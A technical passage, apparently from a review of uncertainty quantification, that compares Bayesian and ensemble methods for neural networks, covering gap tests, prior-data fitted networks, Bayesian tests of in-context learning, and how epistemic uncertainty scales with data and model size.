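Standard tests can miss this problem because they choose test cases at random, so few fall in gaps. For several real regression datasets, Foong and colleagues sorted the cases by one input at a time, set aside the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. Mean-field inference did well on random splits but failed on the gap splits of two datasets, one about energy use in buildings and one about ship engines. It did about as badly there as a plug-in prediction, which scored dozens or hundreds of nats worse than linearised Laplace. On three other datasets, the plug-in prediction was competitive with the Bayesian methods, so a gap only matters if the function behaves unexpectedly inside it.

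Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the random splits without failing badly on the gap splits. This was surprising because linearising adds another approximation. Without linearising, drawing weights from the same normal distribution gave a very poor fit, and the error bars filled the whole plot in the sine-wave example. Linearised Laplace also worked poorly with ReLUs, so these networks used a smooth activation function instead.

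The ship-engine data also shows what the missing width can cost. It has 11,934 cases with 14 inputs, and most of the variation is along one direction, so many cases lie between others. Foong and colleagues gave each method five random cases and then let it request 50 more, always the one with the highest predictive variance. This table gives the error on held-out cases, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

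| Method | One hidden layer, chosen cases | One hidden layer, random cases | Four hidden layers, chosen cases | Four hidden layers, random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process reference | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing cases by their exact variance cut the error to about a third. With one hidden layer, choosing them by the approximate variances was far worse than choosing at random. Mean-field inference repeatedly selected cases far from the origin and none from the clusters nearest to it, as we would expect from the bound.

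### Later repairs

These results are several years old, and newer methods address their causes in different ways. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) approximates the posterior with a distribution over functions instead of weights. It starts from a Gaussian process prior and uses a neural network to describe the approximate posterior. The network's uncertainty then behaves like a Gaussian process's, and the prior is much easier to interpret than one over weights.

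*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) restores some of the missing correlations. It writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and applies the mean-field approximation to those, so weights that share an entry vary together. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and thin matrices with ten columns, the method needs distributions for 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Getting the right width in the gap requires correlations of this kind, but they may not be enough, because deeper mean-field networks could represent the right width and still did not learn it in training.

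A recent gap test comes from Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*. The training inputs form a ring with nothing in the middle, and the table gives the mutual information between the outcome and the model, in nats:

| Method | Empty centre | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha's method | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
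| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Mean-field inference still fails this test, but the other methods at least give wider predictions where data is missing. Vashishtha's method trains ten networks on randomly reweighted data, each with 50 invented observations scattered over the whole region, including the centre. The invented outcomes vary widely, so the networks disagree wherever there is no real data to outweigh the invented data. The width in the centre therefore comes largely from the spread of the invented outcomes, and without the exact Bayesian answer we can't tell whether 1.41 is closer to the right value than 0.29.

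### Networks trained to output the prediction directly

Another approach skips the posterior over weights. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) train what they call a prior-data fitted network to take a whole dataset and a new input, and output the predictive distribution for that input. The prior covers the functions that might have produced the dataset, and the network's weights only serve to compute the answer.

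Each training step draws a function from the prior, uses it to simulate a dataset, and hides one of the outcomes. The network receives the other observations $D$ and the input $x_*$ of the hidden one, and outputs a distribution $q$. The loss is minus the log probability that $q$ gave to the hidden outcome $y_*$. Averaged over everything the prior can generate, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log q(y_*\mid x_*,D)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[H[p(y_*\mid x_*,D)]\bigr]+\mathbb E\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y_*\mid x_*,D)\,\|\,q(y_*\mid x_*,D)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

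Here $p(y_*\mid x_*,D)$ is the distribution of the hidden outcome among simulated datasets that match $D$ and $x_*$, which is exactly the Bayesian predictive distribution. The first term doesn't depend on the network, and the second is zero only if $q=p$, so the exact predictive distribution has the lowest possible loss. Aitchison used the same fact to prove that Bayesian predictions have the lowest expected loss averaged over the prior.

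In a simple coin simulation, we draw the probability of heads $\theta$ uniformly from $[0,1]$, toss the coin $n+1$ times and hide the last toss. Among simulations with $r$ heads in the first $n$ tosses, the hidden toss is heads in a fraction $(r+1)/(n+2)$ of cases, which is Laplace's rule of succession. A network trained to predict the hidden toss from the others must output this fraction to minimize its loss, even though it is never given Bayes' rule or a posterior.

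Müller and colleagues first tested this on Gaussian processes with fixed settings, which have an exact answer. With only two observations, the network's means and intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. The match remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 observations and improved with more training. They also tried priors without an exact formula, such as a Gaussian process with unknown kernel settings. There, their network got closer to the exact prediction than either the best single setting or a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and was over 200 times faster than both. They could rank the methods without knowing the exact prediction because a method's average loss on data from the prior equals its divergence from the exact prediction plus a constant.

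The approach also worked with very little real data. Given 30 labelled cases from each of about 20 datasets, a network trained on a prior over neural networks had an expected calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.066 for boosted decision trees, 0.089 for a mean-field Bayesian network and 0.095 for a Gaussian process. The researchers had reduced every dataset to two equally common classes, which makes calibration easier than in many applications.

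### How close trained networks come to the exact answer

The proof concerns the lowest possible loss, which a trained network may not reach. *TabCUQ* (2026) lists the reasons: the network may be unable to represent the exact answer, training uses a finite number of simulated datasets, and the optimizer may stop at a poor solution. In an estimation problem simple enough to solve exactly, *Universal priors* (2026) found that the difference between the trained network and the exact Bayesian estimator was small compared with the exact estimator's own excess error.

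Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, made a harder comparison. They note that in earlier tests on neural-network priors, the sampling reference did worse than the network it was supposed to check. They used realistic tables of inputs, labels from random neural networks with two hidden layers, and a much more thorough sampler with 24 separate runs per dataset. This time the reference did slightly better than the trained network.

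The remaining error was largest for datasets of sizes that were rare in training. It was largest for small datasets when training used all sizes equally often, and for large datasets when training favoured small ones. A network can therefore be least accurate when data is scarce simply because its designers included few small datasets. Networks trained separately in the same way disagreed, and making them larger didn't remove the disagreement. Averaging several networks consistently improved predictions. But disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all share.

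Even a network that reproduced the Bayesian answer exactly would be only as good as its prior. TabPFN, a widely used network of this kind for data in tables, learned from datasets that its designers simulated using random causal models and random neural networks. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty is tightly linked to the choice of simulations. When the real process is one that the simulations never produce, the network has no exact Bayesian answer to approximate, and nothing in its training constrains the width of its predictions.

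### Recovering epistemic uncertainty from the output

The output of these networks, like the forecast of a single coin toss, doesn't show how much of its width comes from scarce data and how much from noise. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) proves that different combinations of the two can give the same output.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, recover the missing information from how much the prediction moves as examples arrive. Let $g_k$ be the predicted probability after the first $k$ examples, and let $\Delta_k=g_k-g_{k-1}$. For an exact Bayesian, the present epistemic variance equals the expected sum of all future squared movements, which is the identity that Augenblick and Rabin used to test people's beliefs. In ordinary models the movements shrink like $1/k$, so $k^2\Delta_k^2$ has a stable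 average $V$. Adding up $V/k^2$ for all $k$ greater than $n$ gives about $V/n$. The movements so far provide an estimate of $V$:

$$V_n=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\Delta_k^2,\qquad\text{epistemic variance}\approx\frac{V_n}{n}$$

For a coin with a uniform prior, $\Delta_k=(y_k-g_{k-1})/(k+2)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After a head and then a tail, the formula gives a variance of 0.035, while the exact value is 0.050. After 100 tosses alternating between heads and tails, it gives 0.0022, while the exact value is 0.0024. The estimate separates the two cases well, but in this example it is about 30% too low after two tosses and 8% too low after 100.

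Fortini and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate as $n$ grows, under conditions that allow the predictions to drift slightly from exact Bayesian behaviour. Applying it takes $n$ runs of the network and no access to its weights. They tested it on TabPFN with simulated data that had ten inputs, repeating each test 50 times. The 95% intervals are for true probabilities, such as the chance that the outcome lies below a given value:

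| Simulated process | Examples $n$ | Coverage at single points | Width at single points | Coverage at all points together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97% | 0.39 | 88% |
| Linear | 500 | 99% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Linear | 1,000 | 100% | 0.25 | 100% |
| Dependent | 200 | 90% | 0.38 | 68% |
| Dependent | 500 | 97% | 0.33 | 92% |
| Dependent | 1,000 | 99% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Poisson | 200 | 87% | 0.07 | 48% |
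| Poisson | 500 | 90% | 0.07 | 62% |
| Poisson | 1,000 | 98% | 0.10 | 96% |

The last column uses wider intervals, meant to contain the true values at every tested point at once. With 1,000 examples, their coverage is at least 95% in every test. With 200 examples, it is too low in most tests, so the intervals are least reliable when data is scarcest. For the Poisson process, the width also rises with more data, which an epistemic width should not do on average. Still, refitting to resampled data, the usual alternative, had only 85% to 92% coverage at single points with 1,000 examples, and its intervals were no narrower.

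In further simulations with a gap in the inputs, the intervals widened visibly in the gap for six of seven processes and only slightly for the other. But in two classification problems, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low far from all the data. TabPFN's predictions there approach even odds, and the method counts that uncertainty as noise. In the formula, if no example has moved a prediction, every $\Delta_k$ is zero and so is the estimated variance, even if the examples had no bearing on that input. A Gaussian process would report its full prior variance there. Fortini and colleagues also had to assume that the movements in TabPFN's predictions shrink at the usual rate, and they did not check the theorem's conditions on TabPFN itself.

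### Language models learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can also make predictions from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many researchers have suggested that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Language models learn from human text instead of data drawn from a known prior, so we can't compare their predictions with one exact answer, but we can still check properties that every Bayesian prediction must have.

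*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the martingale property, the requirement that imagined data shouldn't change a prediction on average. After 1 head in 2 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. Imagining a head would raise this to 0.6, and imagining a tail would lower it to 0.4. The two are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. A model that fails this test would give a different forecast for the hundredth patient in a trial than for the fifty-first, even when the patients' order doesn't matter.

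Models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 each received a list of observations and continued it many times. When the prompt contained 50 coin tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly passed the test, except for GPT-4's. Continuations of 100 tosses failed more often. In the main test with 100 normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

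Falck and colleagues also checked whether epistemic uncertainty shrank correctly with more data. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured how much the estimates varied. For a Bayesian, this spread falls like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tosses in the prompt. It fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. More advanced models did no better, perhaps because the extra training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received to follow instructions made them worse at continuing random sequences.

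Later work largely agrees that in-context learning isn't exactly Bayesian but disagrees about how much that matters. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) finds that models shown biased coin flips update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and attributes their errors mainly to poor priors. Poor priors do the most harm when there are few examples. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that reordering the examples can change a language model's prediction, which rules out exact Bayesian behaviour, but proposes measuring the size of this failure. Müller and colleagues avoided it by building a network that isn't given the order of its examples.

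*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary task, in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers still in the prompt. The average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift, as did extra training that penalized drift. Both changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

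A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's own earlier answers summarize its uncertainty, so the probabilities could settle without the model learning anything about the question. Like Dawid's coherent forecaster, a model can be self-consistent and still confidently wrong. The error rates that Falck and Kim found may not apply to current models, which are much stronger than the ones they tested.

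## Measurements on trained networks as the data grows

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network that classifies photographs, but researchers can train the network on more and more data and see whether its estimated epistemic uncertainty falls. Most studies estimate the mutual information between the label and the parameters, using an ensemble or repeated dropout predictions, and average it over a fixed test set. This measures how much the predictions differ from one another, which may not match how wrong they are. One study used synthetic images with known label probabilities, so it could measure the error directly.

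### Power laws for images and text

In ordinary models, epistemic uncertainty eventually falls in proportion to $1/n$. Rosso and colleagues tested whether large networks follow the more general rule

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}\approx C\,n^{-\gamma},$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the results. If $\gamma=1$, halving the uncertainty takes twice as much data. It takes four times as much if $\gamma=0.5$, and 32 times as much if $\gamma=0.2$.

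Rosso and colleagues trained several sizes of ResNet on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles of five or ten networks, and a sampling method that treats only the first layer or two as uncertain. They also trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on 250,000 to 1.2 million small ImageNet pictures, and a small GPT-2 language model on 5% to 90% of all additions modulo 97. In most of these tests, epistemic uncertainty fell roughly as a power law in the amount of training data. The exponent depended on the network, the dropout rate and the training settings in ways they could not predict.

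This is good evidence that the uncertainty falls, but weaker evidence that it follows a power law. The CIFAR-10 tests use only four dataset sizes, and the largest is four times the smallest. Over that range, a curve proportional to $1/(n+10{,}000)$ stays within about 5% of a power law with exponent 0.71. At five million images, the curve would be about a third as high as the power law. Extrapolating from four points to much larger datasets, which Rosso and colleagues suggest as a practical use, is therefore risky.

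Their best evidence comes from a much smaller problem, in which a network with two hidden layers of 32 units learns to separate two overlapping crescents of points. The network was small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the training sets ranged from 100 points to a million. Epistemic uncertainty followed a clear power law over the whole range, and a fit to the smaller training sets predicted the uncertainty for the larger ones well. The estimated noise levelled off, as it should when the classes overlap.

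In the image tests, the noise estimate kept falling along with the epistemic uncertainty, although more training images don't make the test images less ambiguous. The problem is clearest in the arithmetic test, where every addition has exactly one right answer and the true noise is therefore zero at every training size. Any noise in the GPT-2 model's estimates was actually epistemic uncertainty.

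The training method can reverse the trend. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to find weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. When Rosso and colleagues combined it with dropout, the ResNets' epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. They suggest that the method increasingly avoids sharp valleys in the loss, where predictions would agree. If so, the reported uncertainty partly reflects the optimizer's search as well as uncertainty due to limited data.

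### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Rosso and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model, on growing subsets of two question datasets. They applied a Laplace approximation to the small set of weights that fine-tuning added. The reported uncertainty did not change as the subsets grew. They think this is because the fine-tuning data was tiny compared with the pretraining data. Another possible reason is that the approximation treated the original weights as known and so left out any uncertainty about them.

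De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They fine-tuned three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, all starting from the same ImageNet weights. The ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty was very low, far lower than that of networks trained from random starts.

Some of this reduction may be justified, because a pretrained network needs fewer examples to learn a new task. But networks with the same starting weights can share the same mistakes, which don't show up in their disagreement. Neither experiment measured how far the predictions were from the correct probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the reduction was justified. This matters in practice because people usually fine-tune an existing large model instead of training several from scratch.

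### Below a thousand images

When data is very scarce, adding more can raise a model's reported uncertainty instead of lowering it. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Mutual information, the uncertainty score, rose with more data up to about a thousand training images, then fell. With large training sets, the score was clearly higher for images the ensemble misclassified than for those it got right. With small ones, it was almost the same for both groups, so it was little help in judging which predictions to trust.

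This is consistent with the results from Rosso and colleagues, whose smallest CIFAR-10 subset had 12,500 images. Both studies found that uncertainty fell as the data grew, over the range of dataset sizes they share. But the measurements on small datasets disagree with the theory.

Disagreement can be low even when there is hardly any data. Suppose ten networks each give all ten classes a probability of 10%. The averaged prediction is as uncertain as possible, but the networks agree perfectly, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty counts as noise. Networks that have barely trained can easily end up close to this state. In a second experiment, Fellaji and Pennerath trained simpler networks, with two fully connected hidden layers, for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, whatever the size of the training set. With 500 images, that is as many weight updates as two passes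 through the full 50,000.

De Jong and colleagues avoided this by making more passes over smaller datasets, with 100 times as many over 1% of the data as over all of it. Mutual information then fell as the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, for ensembles and for three approximate Bayesian methods. In a separate test on the two crescents, they confirmed that networks underfit small datasets without the extra passes. Short training is therefore a likely cause of the rise below a thousand images, but this isn't proven, because they used different networks and only one of their seven training sizes was below a thousand.

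### Does theory rule out a rise?

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a different explanation. They rely on the theorem that, with the exact posterior, another observation can't raise the mutual information on average. In their proof, the expected fall equals the information a new training label gives about the test label. They conclude that when the reported uncertainty rises, the only possible cause is a poor approximation to the posterior.

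That conclusion is too strong because the theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 25% or 75%, and the prior gives 75% a probability of 0.9. The mutual information between the coin's bias and the next toss is 0.070 bits. Averaged over the model's predictions, it falls to 0.062 bits after one toss. But if the true probability of heads is 25%, tails are more common than the model predicts, and a tail brings the probabilities of the two biases closer together. The mutual information then averages 0.114 bits after one toss, even though the calculation is exact. A prior that favours the wrong answer can therefore also make the uncertainty rise.

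Poor approximation is still a reasonable suspect, given how badly these methods did against exact answers in small simulations. Fellaji and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training networks on nested subsets, from 0.5% to 100% of the available data. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 photographs. For the last two, they received features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. The table shows how often the average mutual information fell when the researchers moved to the next larger training set:

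| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Ensemble with "conflictual loss" | 100% | 97% | 98% |

The last row shows their remedy, which is to train ten networks, one for each class, and give each a slight bias towards its own class. The bias is equivalent to adding one invented example of that class for every twenty real ones. With little data, the biases make the networks disagree, as they should. Accuracy hardly changed, and the calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.044 to 0.019. But the mutual information became slightly worse at picking out misclassified images, and the decline was larger on SVHN.

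This method has a fault when data is plentiful. The number of invented examples grows with the real data, so the biases never fade. Take an image whose label is certain, and suppose that each network minimizes its loss exactly. Nine of the networks give the right label a probability of $1/1.05$, or 95%, and each puts the rest on the class it is biased toward. The ensemble's mutual information is then about 0.10 nats, however much data it has. A prior acts more like a fixed number of invented examples, which real data eventually outweighs. The method therefore gets the direction right in these tests, but it would still show uncertainty about the model when none remained.

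### Larger networks disagree less

Reported uncertainty also tends to fall as the network grows. Fellaji and colleagues found that, for deep ensembles on MNIST, mutual information never rose when they moved to the next larger network. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, it rose less than a fifth of the time. They had expected it to rise, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

Fellaji and Pennerath tested whether mutual information could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. The results were worst for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected the most uncertainty. The separation was worse than chance because the unfamiliar pictures tended to get lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. This also happened for small networks trained on many images, and the researchers could not explain why.

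Exact Bayesian uncertainty doesn't always grow with the size of the model, however. In linear regression with uncorrelated features and a fixed prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each coefficient, Fellaji and colleagues give the average epistemic variance as

$$\frac{d}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Doubling $d$ doubles the uncertainty. But in neural networks whose weight priors are scaled to approach a Gaussian process, the exact uncertainty settles at a fixed level as the width grows. So theory doesn't require the uncertainty to keep rising, but it doesn't predict a steady fall towards zero either.

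Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, bases an explanation on a provable result. Suppose we divide many networks into groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat each average as one network's prediction. As the groups grow, the averages all approach the same value by the law of large numbers, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

For example, suppose half of all trained networks are certain that a picture shows a cat and the other half are certain that it shows a dog. The mutual information between the label and the choice of network is 1 bit. If we average random groups of ten, the mutual information between the label and the choice of group is only 0.077 bits. With groups of a hundred it is about 0.007 bits. We have learned nothing about the picture. The disagreement is now inside the groups, as the chain rule shows:

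$$\text{total disagreement}=\text{disagreement between groups}+\text{average disagreement within groups}$$

Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information between them shrank and became slightly less useful for detecting images of house numbers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain.

The conjecture is that a single wide network does something similar internally. If its units act like many small models whose outputs it averages, then an ensemble of wide networks is like an ensemble of groups, and would report too little disagreement. To test whether the disagreement falls, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, starting with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and making both up to 128 times wider. Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, served as the unfamiliar data.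 The last column gives the chance that a random picture of clothes has higher mutual information than a random digit:

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothes | Chance of ranking clothes higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

From the narrow networks to the wide ones, mutual information for digits fell by about three quarters while accuracy barely changed. It fell by only half for clothes, so the ranking improved slightly. The wide networks are therefore no worse for finding the most suspicious images, but a fixed threshold set using the narrow networks would miss many more unfamiliar images if applied to the wide ones.

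These results fit the conjecture but don't prove it. Kirsch also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks in which every random start is supposed to lead to the same trained function. That is true if the networks all start as the same function, such as one that outputs zero everywhere. In the usual set-up they start as different random functions, and some of their disagreement remains after training, even at infinite width, wherever the data doesn't remove it.

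Kirsch then tried to recover the lost disagreement from a single wide network. The method trains ten masks, each of which keeps some of the weights and removes the rest, and rewards them for fitting the training data and for differing from one another. The resulting small networks had almost as much mutual information as an ensemble of separately trained wide ones, but their total entropy was worse at detecting clothes than the original network's entropy. Kirsch also removed a final averaging step from large pretrained image networks and treated the predictions from different parts of the picture as an ensemble, with mixed results.

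The recovered disagreement is weak evidence that wide networks average internally. Masks trained to differ will tend to disagree whether or not the network was already combining separate models. A network can also make different predictions from two parts of a photograph because one shows a dog's face and the other shows grass. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiments don't establish the mechanism.

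Model size also gave less consistent results in the experiments by Rosso and colleagues. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, uncertainty fell only slowly as the models grew, with exponents below 0.2.

### Separating ignorance from noise

If a network's noise estimate falls when the network is trained on more data, the estimate probably included some of the network's ignorance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of uncertainty estimates on ImageNet and found that no existing method measured noise and ignorance separately. De Jong and colleagues report that the two estimates in those tests had a correlation of at least 0.78 across ImageNet images and 0.88 across CIFAR-10 images.

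De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation isn't necessarily a failure. If a dataset's blurred photographs mostly show rare animals, noise and ignorance are both high for the same pictures, and even perfect estimates of the two would be correlated. To test whether an estimate responds to the wrong source of uncertainty, they change one source at a time. In one experiment they train on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the estimate of ignorance (the epistemic estimate). In the other they randomly swap 0% to 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly the noise estimate.

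Both parts of this test are necessary. The total entropy of the prediction usually falls with more data and rises with noisier labels, so it would look like a good measure of ignorance in the first experiment and of noise in the second, even though it does not separate the two.

Wimmer and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to rise when labels become noisier, because noisy labels make the boundaries between classes harder to learn, while de Jong and colleagues expect it to stay about the same. In the normal model with known noise, the answer depends on how epistemic uncertainty is measured. After $n$ measurements with a flat prior, the epistemic variance is $\sigma^2/n$, which grows with the noise, but the mutual information is $\frac12\log(1+1/n)$, which doesn't depend on $\sigma^2$. The requirement that de Jong and colleagues impose is therefore reasonable for mutual information, at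 least in this simple case.

They tested four methods on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain signals. No method passed every part of the test. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate did very well. Its correlation with the error rate was 0.97 when the amount of data changed and only 0.02 when the label noise changed. The noise estimate responded correctly to label noise, but its correlation with the error rate was also about 0.95 in absolute value when only the amount of data changed. The epistemic estimate therefore worked, but the two estimates did not work as a pair, as Mucsányi and colleagues said.

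As the data grows, the noise estimate rises in some studies and falls in others. It fell in the image tests by Rosso and colleagues and in most of those by Wimmer and colleagues. In the tests by de Jong and colleagues, it usually rose for networks trained from scratch but fell for pretrained ones. Differences in training probably explain at least part of this. A network that makes thousands of passes through a few hundred images can memorize their labels and give almost certain predictions for every image, so its noise estimate is too low. A network whose training stops early still gives uncertain predictions for every image, so its noise estimate is too high. As the dataset grows, the estimate rises in the first case and falls in the second, even though the ambiguity of the test images stays the same.

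De Jong and colleagues averaged each estimate over a whole test set, which also limits how much these tests can help someone decide whether to trust a particular prediction. They point out that an estimate can respond correctly on average and still be wrong for individual images.

### Measuring the actual error

The studies above all measure models' predictions. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, measured how far predictions were from the correct probabilities. They used normalizing flows, networks that turn random numbers into images through reversible steps and can calculate the exact probability density of any image. They trained one flow on photographs of cats, one on dogs and one on wild animals, then froze the flows and used them to generate new labelled images.

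For any image $x$, each flow gives the density $p(x\mid y)$ for its class $y$. With the three classes equally common, Bayes' rule gives the correct label probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')}$$

These are exact for the artificial world that the flows define. Khorasani and colleagues could therefore split a classifier's average loss into noise and error without asking the classifier about its own uncertainty. As with prior-data fitted networks, the noise is the average entropy of the correct probabilities, and the error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between them and the prediction. The noise was 0.012 nats for these images, and no classifier can have a lower average loss. Here is the error, in nats, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, neither of them pretrained:

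| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The ResNet's error fell with each increase in data, ending at a sixth of its initial value. The transformer was more accurate than the ResNet with 100 images, but increasing the data to 40,000 images reduced its error by only 11%, and it did better with 5,000 images than with 40,000. This isn't surprising, because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need pretraining or very large datasets. A lot of data doesn't guarantee a small error if the network or its training is unsuitable.

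Khorasani and colleagues call this error epistemic, but it isn't the same as mutual information. The error is measured on a single trained network and includes mistakes from poor training or an unsuitable design. The table doesn't show whether an ensemble of these transformers would have given an uncertainty estimate large enough to reflect the remaining error.

Some of the paper's broader claims fit these numbers poorly. According to the paper, the error follows a clean power law and keeps shrinking after the total loss appears to level off. But with 40,000 images, the ResNet's total loss is $0.012+0.026=0.038$ nats, and most of that is error, so the noise is too small to hide much of a further fall in the error. The transformer's total loss is 0.129 nats, more than three times as high, although the paper describes the two as similar. The fitted exponent for a larger ResNet is 0.039, which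 would mean that the error falls by only 16% between 100 and 10,000 images, whereas ResNet-18's error fell by 79% over the same range. Until someone explains the difference, the measured errors are more useful than the fitted exponents.

The results also depend on how closely the flows' images resemble real ones. Khorasani and colleagues found that the generated animal images had only 56% to 69% of the fine texture variation of real photographs. When they repeated the experiment with a thousand ImageNet classes, the error fell less steadily. It hardly improved between about 2,000 and 10,000 images, and for one small network it rose before falling again. They think this network was overconfident when it had little data.

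The same synthetic images would allow a more direct test of whether reported uncertainty is the right size. Under exact Bayesian inference with a correct prior and model, the mutual information equals the expected divergence between the true label probabilities and the averaged prediction. Researchers could train an ensemble on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of these images and compare the disagreement among its members with its actual divergence at each size. None of these studies made that comparison. They show that reported uncertainty usually falls when networks train from scratch on thousands of examples, and that a ResNet's actual error falls too, but they don't show that the two fall by the same amount.

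## Tests on data unlike the training data

Most of the measurements so far used test data similar to the training data. Users most need a warning when a new case is unlike the training data, because the prediction is then more likely to be wrong and there are no similar labelled examples to check it against. A Bayesian model with the right prior and likelihood would provide this warning. But far from the training data, the width comes mostly from the prior, and users can't use the training data to check whether the prior is right there.

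Tests on unfamiliar inputs can measure three separate properties: whether predictions widen, whether they widen enough to stay calibrated, and whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on ordinary photographs and right about 95% of them. On blurred photographs, its average confidence falls to 85%, but it is right about only 60%. Its predictions have widened, but not nearly enough to stay calibrated. If the wrong answers are also the 40% with the lowest confidence, a user can still find them by ranking the predictions by confidence, even though the probabilities are miscalibrated.

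### Corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of methods under changes like these. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. This table gives the expected calibration error over the 80 combinations:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
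|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Ensembles of ten networks held up best under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage isn't simply due to their size. Mean-field inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

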